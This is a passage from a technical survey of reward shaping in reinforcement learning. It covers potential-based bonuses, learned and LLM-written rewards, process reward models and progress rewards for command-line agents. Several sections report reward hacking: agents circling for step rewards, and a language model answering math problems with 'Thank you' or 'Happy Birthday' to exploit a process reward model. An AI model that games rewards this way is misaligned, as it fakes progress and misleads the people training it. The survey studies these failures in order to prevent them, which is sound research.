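Dividing by powers of γ offsets the extra discounting at the later step, so the bonus's discounted total is always zero and no policy can gain from it. The proof requires episodes that end and a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Visit counts, prediction errors and RND meet the second condition, but empowerment, a bonus for states that give the agent more control over its future, generally does not.

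A bonus that always adds up to zero over an episode can still help, because the agent receives it long before the last step cancels it with a penalty. Until the agent's value estimates account for that penalty, it has an incentive to explore. But the penalty is large, so the agent may learn to avoid the end of the episode, where the goal is. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from every step, which makes the final penalty about zero on average.

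They also tried offsetting each bonus sooner, a fixed number of steps after the agent received it. The table shows the results in the key-and-door task with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995.

| Reward | Training steps needed | Steps per episode afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | never learned | 635 |
| Plain visit bonus | 6.1 million | 62 |
| Repaid at the end | never learned | 635 |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.3 million | 51 |
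| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.2 million | 38 |
| Repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.7 million | 38 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.9 million | 36 |

All five versions that take back the bonus have the same guarantee, which the plain bonus lacks, yet an agent trained with one of them learned nothing in 10 million steps, while an agent trained with another learned five times as fast as with the plain bonus. The designer must now choose when to take back the bonus and whether to subtract its average, and Forbes and colleagues have no general rule for either choice. In the easier setting, where the plain bonus barely affected the optimal policy, the agent learned slightly more slowly with PBIM than with the plain bonus.

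The visit bonus in this experiment also relied on some knowledge of the task. Forbes and colleagues counted states by the agent's position and whether it was carrying the key, both read from inside the simulator. Every cell therefore counted as new again after the agent picked up the key. A count based on position alone would have given no bonus for the key, and a count that included every detail of the grid would have had far more states to reward.

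### Exploration as progress in knowledge

Lidayan and colleagues object to taking the bonus back at the end of every episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They start from a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, a model in which the agent's state includes everything it has observed so far. For example, a robot that has already searched the left half of a maze is in a different state from a robot in the same cell that hasn't.

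Write V(s, h) for the best expected return from physical state s after a history h of observations, and h₀ for the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything. Lidayan and colleagues divide this value into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

The part in brackets is the *value of information*, the extra return the agent can expect because of what it has learned. The rest is the *value of opportunity*, which is how good the physical state would be for an agent that had learned nothing. Being close to a known goal raises the value of opportunity. Searching an empty room raises the value of information, because the agent no longer has to look there. Watching television for an hour adds to the agent's history but raises neither value, unless something on the screen helps with the task.

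In this model, a potential can depend on the whole history. The shaping term is γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h and h′ are the histories before and after the latest step. Lidayan and colleagues prove that such a term eventually preserves near-optimal policies if the potential has an upper limit and never decreases during training. Over an episode, the shaping terms cancel as before and leave the potential at the last step, which depends on what the agent did. But a potential that never decreases and has an upper limit must eventually stop rising noticeably, after which no policy can gain much by raising it.

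They demonstrate this with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9, pulling a new lever earns 0.9 more shaping reward than pulling an old one. After the agent has tried all 100, every pull earns 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, so the shaping no longer favors any lever. Agents with this potential tried more levers than agents without it and learned to pull the rewarding lever every time. Agents rewarded for varied behavior kept switching between the rewarding lever and useless ones.

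As in the four-cell corridor, discounting makes leftover potential worth more in a short episode. This is harmless in the hill-climbing task Mountain Car, where the aim is to finish quickly. Lidayan and colleagues compared three rewards in this task. Agents rewarded for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential was safe but didn't speed up learning, possibly because agents lost reward whenever the car rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, sped up learning and kept the optimal policy.

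The same approach can stop a prediction bonus from rewarding an agent for watching television indefinitely. Lidayan and colleagues split the bonus into two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model, which marks unfamiliar states. The other is the best accuracy the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of test cases. Watching television can't raise that accuracy forever, and staying in front of it can't raise the total return from the fixed model's error. The program may occasionally replace the fixed model and the test cases, but only between episodes.

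A potential can meet both conditions without being useful. The number of different television channels seen so far has a limit and never decreases, but using it as a potential would reward an agent the first time it saw each channel. The designer has to know something about the task to know that levers matter and channels don't. The greatest distance reached in Mountain Car is a good potential because someone knew that the car has to climb. The value of information also depends on the task, since it is defined as how much the information adds to the task return.

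### Novelty in task-relevant features

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, try to learn which differences matter instead of having a designer specify them. Their method, TEB, measures how far apart two states are by

d = c_R × (difference in reward) + c_T × (distance between the states that follow)

where c_R is positive and c_T is at least 0 and less than 1. This is a *bisimulation metric*. Two camera images of a robot that differ only in the lighting have a distance of zero, because they lead to the same rewards and the same future. TEB uses a state's distance from the average of a batch of recent experience as a potential, so the agent earns a bonus for moving toward states that are unusual in ways that affect the task.

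The difficulty is that a sparse reward is almost always zero. If D is the largest distance between any two states and Δ the largest difference in reward, then D can be at most c_R × Δ + c_T × D, which means that

D ≤ c_R × Δ / (1 − c_T)

When there is no reward, Δ and every distance are zero. Liang and colleagues therefore replace the actual rewards with the output of a network trained to predict the rewards over the next several steps. They add random noise to these predictions and never let it shrink to zero, which keeps the distances above zero.

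TEB did better than every other method tested, including a prediction-error bonus, on six robot tasks with camera images and sparse rewards, using three training runs per task. Its best success rates were 98 percent for pushing an object back and 88 percent for pulling with a stick. In one of the mazes with no reward, it visited 87 percent of the maze in 100,000 steps, compared with 71 percent for the next-best method and 42 percent for RND. In a maze with a bottleneck, its lead over the next-best method was only 47 to 46 percent.

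The maze results show that TEB can explore without a task reward, but they don't show that it can identify what is relevant without one. In the mazes, the program received the agent's position directly, so it didn't have to learn which parts of an image to ignore. The predictor learns about the task only from task rewards. Until the agent has found one, differences between predictions come from noise and the network's random starting weights, which keep the distances from collapsing but contain no information about the goal.

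Liang and colleagues also prove that their bonus preserves the optimal policy, but the proof assumes that the potential depends only on the state. The potential they define also depends on the predicted reward for the agent's action, so it needs the correction that Wiewiora and colleagues introduced in 2003 for potentials that depend on actions.

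## Shaping terms found by search or written by language models

A curiosity bonus is independent of the task, so the designer does not need to define progress. A program can instead look for a reward that suits the task, either by testing many candidates or by having a language model write them.

### The best reward for a given agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated reward design as a search problem. The designer specifies a learning agent, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments and a fitness function F, which corresponds to the task metric. The optimal reward is

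r* = the candidate r with the highest average F(h)

where h is everything the agent does, from its first step to its last, while it learns with reward r in a randomly chosen environment. The score therefore counts how fast the agent learns as well as how well it performs in the end. The definition also applies to one particular agent, so a different algorithm may have a different optimal reward.

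They introduced the Hungry Thirsty task to test this idea. A program tried 3,240 combinations of the four rewards with Q-learning agents that each ran for 75,000 steps. The best combination, in the order used earlier, was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5].

The task metric gives no credit for drinking, but under this reward, drinking reduces a hungry agent's loss from 0.05 to 0.01 per step by ending its thirst. The agent still loses reward while it stays at the water, so it can't gain from staying there as it could under the rewards of participants P25 and P23.

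Every reward that beat the best reward that ignored thirst was also higher when the agent was not thirsty than when it was. Fitness peaked when this difference was 0.04. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

An expert ranking the four conditions from best to worst would be unlikely to give 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. However, the order of these two numbers may not mean much, since Singh and colleagues left the fed conditions out of their analysis of thirst because agents were rarely in them.

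Rewards of the form [0, 0, x, x], which include the plain metric, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that an agent whose value estimates start near zero explores more when it can also receive negative rewards. In Booth and colleagues' later search, the best reward at the same discount factor penalized hunger but ignored thirst. Their agents trained for 400,000 steps, more than five times as long as Singh and colleagues' agents, so the extra guidance toward water may have mattered less.

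In a second experiment, the search found a reward that resembled curiosity. Two boxes contained food, and the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards penalized a hungry agent less on steps when a box was half open, so agents learned to open boxes before there was any food in them. Unlike a general novelty bonus, this reward encouraged only the kind of exploration that would later help agents get food.

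The program could find it because the researchers had let rewards depend on the state of the boxes and had chosen a world small enough for an exhaustive search.

### Learning an intrinsic reward during training

Zheng and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a method that adjusts the reward while the agent learns. One neural network chooses actions and another produces an intrinsic reward for each state and action. Training alternates between two levels:

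1. The program updates the policy to increase the sum of the task reward and the intrinsic reward.
2. It updates the intrinsic reward so that the policy update in step 1 would have earned more task reward.

Write θ′ for the policy's parameters after step 1, η for the parameters of the intrinsic reward, and J for the expected task return. The program calculates the direction for step 2 with the chain rule:

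∂J/∂η = ∂J/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂η

The second factor measures how a change in the intrinsic reward would have changed the policy, and the first measures how that change in the policy affects the task return. For example, if a higher intrinsic reward for jumping would have made the agent jump more often, and jumping tends to earn points, the program raises the reward for jumping.

The program estimates the first factor from the task rewards in recorded episodes. If the agent has never received a task reward, the estimate is zero apart from errors in the value network, so it provides no useful signal for training the intrinsic reward. The method can therefore turn occasional task rewards into more frequent guidance, but it can't direct an agent toward its first success.

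Agents with the learned reward scored higher than agents trained on the game score alone in all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10 percent in nine. But Zheng and colleagues tried six weights for the intrinsic reward and four values of another setting, then reported the best results, while the comparison agents kept their default settings.

They tested five simulated robots without tuning for individual tasks, withholding the task rewards and delivering them every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four robots and hurt the fifth, the four-legged Ant. In three of the five tasks, agents trained on the learned reward alone did about as well. The network had therefore captured much of what the task rewarded, though a reward that arrives every 20 steps is much less sparse than one that arrives only at success.

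### Learning how far to trust a shaping term

A designer may already have a shaping term but not know whether it helps. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, kept the designer's term f and learned a weight z for it in each situation:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

As in the method of Zheng and colleagues, the policy learns from the combined reward, and the program adjusts the weights to increase only the task reward. A weight of zero switches off the designer's term, and a negative weight reverses its sign.

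In one experiment, agents had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The task reward was −1 if the pole fell, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. A helpful shaping term gave 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightened the pole. In the version with two possible pushes, PPO agents kept the pole up for about 170 steps without the shaping term and close to 200 with it.

Hu and colleagues then replaced the term with a deliberately harmful one, which subtracted 0.1 whenever the pole became straighter. Agents that simply added this term to the task reward did badly throughout training, as did agents using the 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues, which was supposed to make any shaping term safe. But two of the three versions of the new method did about as well as agents without shaping, or better. They had learned negative weights, which turned the penalty for straightening the pole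 into a bonus. New agents that started with these learned weights learned faster and did better than agents without shaping.

This harmful term was an easy case because it still contained the right information, only with the wrong sign. Hu and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which the term was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. Here their method did better than the alternatives, including a single learned weight for all situations, which had worked best when the term was entirely helpful or entirely harmful.

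When shaping rewards were drawn at random between −1 and 1, the best version reached 150 steps in the task with two pushes, fewer than the 170 agents reached without shaping. The program could reduce the harm from a meaningless term but not eliminate it, because it had to learn during training that the term was meaningless.

### Eureka and its successors

These methods extract information from the task reward. A language model can add information from elsewhere, such as the fact that a hand has to reach an object before turning it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the first widely used system of this kind. It gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a description of the task and the simulator's source code without any reward function. The system then repeated three steps:

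1. The model writes 16 reward functions as computer programs.
2. The system trains an agent with each one that runs and scores the agent by the task metric.
3. It gives the model the best program, its score, and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions.

The record helps the model identify which part of a reward to change, which it can't do from a score alone. If one part stays constant throughout training, for example, the agent may not be learning anything from it.

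Eureka matched or beat human-written rewards on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83 percent). For each task, it ran five separate searches of five rounds each, testing up to 400 candidate rewards. The researchers who designed the tasks had written the human rewards, and the training settings suited those rewards. But these researchers did not get to choose among hundreds of candidates using the same metric as the final comparison. The result therefore reflects both the model's knowledge and the size of the search.

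Later systems mostly try to search more efficiently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLREF* that Eureka and its successors lose good ideas because the model rewrites the whole reward program each time. Their system stores the parts of a reward separately and returns to the previous collection when no new version performs well enough. The model proposes a weight for each part, and the system adjusts it according to how closely that part's reward correlated with the agent's performance. On 17 robot tasks, the system beat earlier methods by 25.2 percent in locomotion and 6.6 percent in manipulation.

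This way of assigning credit doesn't prove that a part of the reward helped, because that part may rise with performance while the agent is getting better for other reasons. Training the agent again without that part would be a better test, but it would take more compute.

Other systems change how they use the model. *R^2E* (2026) assigns different roles to parallel copies of it, and *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides a task into short subtasks so that each reward can be simpler. Researchers usually test these ideas with different simulators and amounts of training, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared existing methods using the same feedback and amount of training. A combination of a few simple design choices did significantly better than the published methods in the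 comparison.

### How model-written rewards fail

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes language models make when writing rewards. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write rewards for four simulated robots and nine MiniGrid tasks, in which agents had to find keys, unlock doors, move obstacles or reach a goal. They then trained PPO agents on these rewards.

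One common failure was *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In a grid where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, the model assigned a reward of 0.02 to every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, as the bicycle-riding agent of 1998 had, and succeeded in only about 5 percent of episodes.

The model's other common failure was misunderstanding the program's interface. For example, it confused the numbers that stand for different actions or used information that the simulator did not provide. These errors disappeared when the researchers gave the model complete documentation. Less often, a bonus was too small to guide the agent.

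To catch such failures, Wang and colleagues first trained an agent for 500 episodes and checked the results with simple rules. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 percent, the program warned the model of reward hacking. If the average was below 0.1 and the success rate below 10 percent, it warned that the shaping might be too weak. The model then revised its reward, up to three times, before a full training run of 3,000 episodes. The table shows final success rates in six tasks, averaged over ten runs.

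| Task | No shaping | Model's first reward | After revision | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8×8 grid | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Unlock a door, pick up a box | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Gap in a line of lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Four connected rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |
| Move a ball, unlock, pick up a box | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

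Model-written rewards helped most in tasks with clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key. In the lava and four-room tasks, agents did better without shaping. In the last task, none of the rewards worked, including the human-written one.

The 87 percent in the corridor task is uncertain. Five smaller reruns of the same method, with three to five runs each, averaged between 35 and 71 percent. Success depends heavily on which reward the model writes. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five model-written rewards for the 8×8 key-and-door task, using the same five random seeds for each. The choice of reward explained an estimated 96 percent of the variation in success.

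### What the diagnosis contributed

The improvement after revision could have come from the warnings, a list of common mistakes in the prompt, or trying again. Wang and colleagues removed these one at a time.

| Information given to the model for revision | Key and door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 69% | 12% |
| The same, plus a list of common mistakes | 88% | 71% |
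| The same, plus warnings about the current reward | 98% | 87% |

In the corridor task, most of the gain came from the list. The additional gain from the warnings was not statistically significant in either task. People had written the list after examining earlier failures, so part of the improvement came from human expertise in the prompt.

In a stricter test, the model received the list and full documentation before writing its first reward. With the larger model Claude Opus 5, revision then raised success from 91 to 99.9 percent in the key-and-door task and from 84 to 99.9 percent in the corridor. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the first reward for the key-and-door task already achieved 99.5 percent, and with Haiku, revision slightly lowered success in the corridor. None of the six comparisons (three models on two tasks) was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With better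 models and prompts, the first rewards needed less repair.

The warnings also produced false alarms. Suppose an agent receives one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up a key and 0.4 for opening a door. If it reliably does both but hasn't yet reached the goal, it earns 0.6 with no successes, so the rule flags reward hacking even though the agent is making progress. In a test with only three runs, removing this rule raised success in the corridor task from 71 to 100 percent.

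The failure was systematic for the robots that had to run or hop. These tasks have no success condition, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside average rewards of around 2,000. It reported reward hacking after every trial, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checked whether the reward was still rising. This stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the results. The hopping robot gained more from extra training time. It reached a return of 882 with its standard reward, compared with 525 for the original revision method over the same total number of episodes.

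### Judging a reward too early

All of these systems have to choose the best reward by comparing the agents that each reward produces. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *RHYVE* that such comparisons can be misleading while the agent is still weak. They saved an agent at several points in training, continued training from each point with different rewards, and compared the results using the task metric.

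In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, early comparisons of candidate rewards were unstable or favored a dense reward that helped the arm get started. Later comparisons favored a reward closer to the actual task. An early test might therefore have rejected the reward that was better in the long run.

Agents trained briefly on the dense reward before switching to the later one reached an average peak score of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for agents trained on the later reward from the start. Final scores were much lower, at 0.163 and 0.022, because many agents lost what they had learned. The same switch raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of rewards written by a language model, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another, so a fixed schedule still needs to be tested with each set of rewards.

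### Turning a model's judgment into a potential

The reward programs above generally lack the potential-based form, so a mistake in them can change the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko instead use a model's judgment as a potential. They give a vision-language model two pictures of the scene and a short description of the goal, and the model outputs which picture is closer to the goal or outputs no preference.

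A neural network then learns to give each picture a score, r, that fits these answers. It assumes that the probability of preferring picture i to picture j is

exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

so a picture with a score one point higher should win about 73 percent of the time. The program converts each score into a potential between 0 and 0.9:

Φ = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r))

If the agent moves from a picture scored 0 to one scored 1, the potential rises from 0.45 to about 0.66. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives a shaping reward of about 0.20. As training continues, the program collects new answers, updates the potential and recalculates the stored shaping rewards.

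Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave, with five training runs each. They used two fairly small open-weight models. The method sped up learning in all seven tasks compared with the sparse reward alone, though only slightly in two. In the button task, agents learned faster with the method than with a detailed human-designed reward.

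The models' judgments were often poor. On pictures from successful attempts, they chose the better of two pictures 75 percent of the time in the microwave task, 59 percent in the button task, and 48 to 49 percent in the drawer- and door-opening tasks. Always choosing the same side would have been right 49.5 percent of the time. In the four tasks that used Ovis2, the model chose the second picture in 81 to 94 percent of comparisons. Because the program chooses pairs at random, this bias adds contradictory answers instead of consistently favoring one kind of scene.

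For comparison, the researchers added a learned score directly to the reward at each step. This helped about as much in two of the tasks, but in three others it interfered with learning a good policy. The potential-based version was more robust to wrong judgments.

In another test, with 20 runs per condition, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave correct answers a fixed share of the time. Agents could learn to open the door even when every answer was wrong. They started more slowly than agents with only the sparse reward but eventually did better, perhaps because even a misleading potential made them explore more. The benefit became clear when at least 60 percent of the answers were correct. Since wrong answers could also improve results, the small gains in the drawer and door tasks are weak evidence that the vision-language model gave useful information about those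 tasks.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a text model in a similar way. It divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress toward the current one from 0 to 1. They argue that the optimal policy is safe however wrong the scores are, but their formula uses the same subgoal g for both potentials:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

The shaping terms therefore fail to cancel when the subgoal changes. Ignoring discounting, if the agent completes "pick up the key" with a score of 1 and "open the door" starts at 0.2, the agent keeps the difference of 0.8 as extra reward. Scoring the state the agent has just entered against the new subgoal would fix this. Their numerical check could not reveal the problem because it used a three-state example in which the subgoal never changed.

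They also measured how well the model planned. On average, its plans for 20 MiniGrid tasks covered 54.8 percent of the correct subgoals and included 5.3 unnecessary ones. In a trial run, the program that checked whether a subgoal was complete did not recognize the wording of the model's plans.

### What the designer still has to supply

Müller and Kudenko write that their method removes the need for expert-designed shaping terms, and Hu and colleagues write that theirs can free engineers from tuning rewards. The table lists what people still had to provide.

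| Method | Measure of success | Training needed to find the reward | Other knowledge of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Fitness function | Agents for thousands of candidate rewards | The features a reward can depend on |
| Zheng and colleagues | Task reward that the agent already receives sometimes | Learned during training, plus tuning | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Task reward | Learned during training | A shaping term |
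| Eureka | Fitness function | Up to 400 agents per task | Task description and simulator code |
| Wang and colleagues | Success signal | Up to three short trials | Description of the simulator and common mistakes |
| Müller and Kudenko | Sparse task reward | Learned during training | Goal description and suitable images |

The entries in the last column can involve more knowledge than they appear to. When they used a vision-language model, Müller and Kudenko removed colored markers from the pictures, specified which burner the robot should turn on, and explained that the light switch was above the stove. Wang and colleagues gave the reward function direct access to whether the agent was carrying an object. Even a system that evolves its own rewards may start from human work. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, begins with a simplified version of a reward from an earlier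 project.

Most of the methods also depend on fast simulation. Eureka used a simulator that could speed up training by up to a thousand times, and its rewards relied on quantities such as the exact position of each fingertip. On a physical robot, each candidate would take much longer to test, and measuring those quantities would require installing sensors. Methods that learn the reward during a single training run don't have to test each candidate separately, and a reward based on camera images reduces the need for extra sensors.

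Every method needs a correct measure of success because it uses that measure to decide which rewards are good. Suppose the metric in the brick-stacking task counted a brick as lifted whenever its bottom face was high enough. A search would then favor rewards that taught the robot to turn the brick over. A language model might avoid this mistake when writing the reward, but the system would still rank its candidates by the faulty metric.

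In tasks such as stacking bricks, experts can usually describe success more easily than progress, so these methods save them work. Reward design for driving is harder to automate this way because the metric has to balance the risk of a crash against the benefit of arriving. Most of the published rewards that Knox and colleagues checked got this balance wrong.

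## Progress rewards for language-model agents

Language models can write rewards for robots, but they also learn from rewards. On long tasks, they face the same problem as the robot in the maze. An agent may spend hours reading files, writing code and running commands before a program called a *verifier* checks the result and returns a pass or a fail. If every attempt fails, all get the same reward and the agent has nothing to learn from.

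### Groups in which every attempt fails

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task instead of training a critic. If attempt i earns a reward of R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the steps of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

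If an agent makes eight attempts and one passes, the passing attempt has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, whether it was one line short of a solution or never got started. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero.

An agent that passes with probability p fails all G attempts in a group with probability (1 − p)^G. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that, for groups of eight, this probability is 66 percent when p is 0.05 and 92 percent when p is 0.01. Increasing the group size lowers these probabilities only gradually. With 24 attempts, the number Hu and colleagues used in training, they are still 29 and 79 percent.

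Developers can discard these groups and sample other tasks, which wastes little computation when the groups are rare. On hard tasks, discarding them wastes most of the computation, and the agent practices only what it can already do.

### Scoring each step

One remedy is a *process reward model*, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained one on mathematical solutions whose individual steps had been judged by people.

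Process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions. On the MATH benchmark, a language model answered 42.4 percent of problems correctly with a single attempt. Accuracy rose to 62.6 percent when Cheng and colleagues' model picked the best of 1,024 attempts, compared with 57.4 percent when the most common answer was used.

Researchers who use a process reward model to select solutions usually judge each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. In training, however, the standard return adds up the step scores. Cheng and colleagues argue that this mismatch is the main reason language models learn to exploit process reward models.

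A real attempt at a problem about rotating a complex number illustrates this. The model wrote three steps thinking about the problem and six solving it, some of them wrong. The table shows each step's score and its return under both rules, without discounting or comparison with other attempts.

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Return under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
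| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, training makes the thinking steps more likely, even though the attempt failed, and the solving steps less likely. The model learns to think about problems without solving them. It would have earned 2.71 instead of 2.54 if it had stopped after the third step, and 9 if it had padded the response to ten thinking steps that each scored 0.9.

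Under the minimum rule, the return is the worst step's score for every step up to and including that one, and zero for later steps. Padding no longer helps, because no return can exceed the score of a single step. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version, which multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). A smaller T brings the result closer to the strict minimum.

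Under the minimum rule, the model still has an incentive to stop early, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If this attempt had stopped after the third step, its minimum would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70, higher than that of a correct solution whose weakest step scored 0.7. But training on a failed attempt no longer reinforces the thinking steps, so the model has less incentive to stop after them.

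### What the minimum rule achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average benchmark score was about 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks for agents trained with the minimum rule or with a check of the final answer.

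| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Final answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as final answers and needed only about 30 percent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. Combining the two did best with all three models. For one model, the combination's average of 53.3 percent depends heavily on a single benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 percent and the other two methods scored 60 percent. Without AMC23, the combination averages 46.0 percent for that model, and the other two methods average 45.4 and 45.3 percent.

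These scores come from the best version of each model saved during training, so they don't show what happened later. In every experiment that used only step scores, the model eventually learned to exploit them. Around step 270 of one run, the step scores rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

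Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a polite opening can't reflect that no solution follows. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems prevented such responses, but the checker also failed in a run with doubled step scores. It accepted some long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

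### Building a task around its answer

A process reward model estimates from the text whether a step is good. Hu and colleagues avoid this estimation by building tasks whose correct intermediate results they already know. Their system, Tev, trains agents that use the command line.

In one task, the agent has to rebuild a retailer's sales database from six months of messy files. A program first generates the correct data, including customers, products and transactions. It divides the work into stages and records which stages depend on others. It then writes the data to files and damages them in specific ways, such as duplicating some records and deleting others. The agent receives the damaged files and instructions, but not the correct data.

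The team built 1,170 tasks this way, in fields such as data engineering, security and quantum computing. A typical attempt by Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash took 12.4 minutes, about six times as long as in the slowest earlier training set they measured.

After every turn, the program compares the agent's files with the correct results and calculates a potential between 0 and 1:

Φ(s) = w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + …

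The weights w add up to 1, and each c is the lowest score among a stage and all the stages it depends on. For example, sales totals depend on the table of transactions, so if the table scores 0.3 and the totals score 0.9, the totals count as only 0.3. An agent that fills in plausible totals without building the table gets no credit for them.

The agent's reward for each turn is 0.25 times the change in Φ. If it overwrites a correct table and Φ falls from 0.69 to 0.26, it loses about 0.11. Repairing the table earns the same amount back. A pass adds 1 at the end. Because Φ starts at zero and there is no discounting, the total for an attempt is

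R = (1 for a pass, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

To guard against exploits, the team included a task only if 14 attempts to game it all scored zero and the progress measure Φ rose steadily along a correct solution. The progress measure and the verifier also use separate code, so an error in one doesn't carry over to the other. These checks don't rule out exploits that nobody thought to try.

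Hu and colleagues tested whether Φ could distinguish between failed attempts by running 24 groups of eight attempts on versions of the database task. None of the 192 attempts earned the reward for passing, but Φ varied within every group. One agent built a complete database but never submitted it.

### What training gained

The team used Tev to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. The table shows the share of attempts that fully solved a task. It covers subsets of Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, and all of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has shorter tasks.

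| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 18 | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 22 | 9% | 14% | 53% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 18 | 4% | 10% | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 76% | 79% | – |

With five attempts per task, the model solved three of 18 Agents' Last Exam tasks (17 percent) at least once before training and five (28 percent) after. The score after training matched those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

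Hu and colleagues designed the training tasks around the fields in Agents' Last Exam, and both the training set and the exam include cleaning up a retail database and cutting a cloud-computing bill. No training task shares eight consecutive words with a test task, but the subjects overlap, so the gains on Terminal-Bench are better evidence than gains on the exam that the skills carry over to new work.

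Experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, separate the effect of the reward from that of the tasks. When the model trained with only pass-or-fail rewards, its average score on Agents' Last Exam stayed at 0.25. With progress rewards on the same tasks, the score rose to 0.29, and the number of tasks solved at least once in five attempts rose from one to two. Each training step also took 9.0 GPU-hours instead of 16.7, probably because the program discarded fewer groups.

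Another version rewarded agents each turn for the level of Φ rather than the change in Φ. Its average score was also 0.29, but the agents made longer attempts and more often ran out of space before submitting. They could keep collecting reward for work they had already done, like the robot arm that held its brick instead of stacking it.

### When partial credit changes the goal

Hu and colleagues deliberately give up policy invariance by not resetting the potential to zero at the end of an episode. If they did reset it, the shaping rewards would add up to zero for every attempt, and a group of failed attempts would again all have the same total reward.

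A weaker guarantee still holds. A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one earns at most 0.25, so an agent never gains by giving up a certain pass for partial progress. If some policy passes every time, it is the best policy under both rewards.

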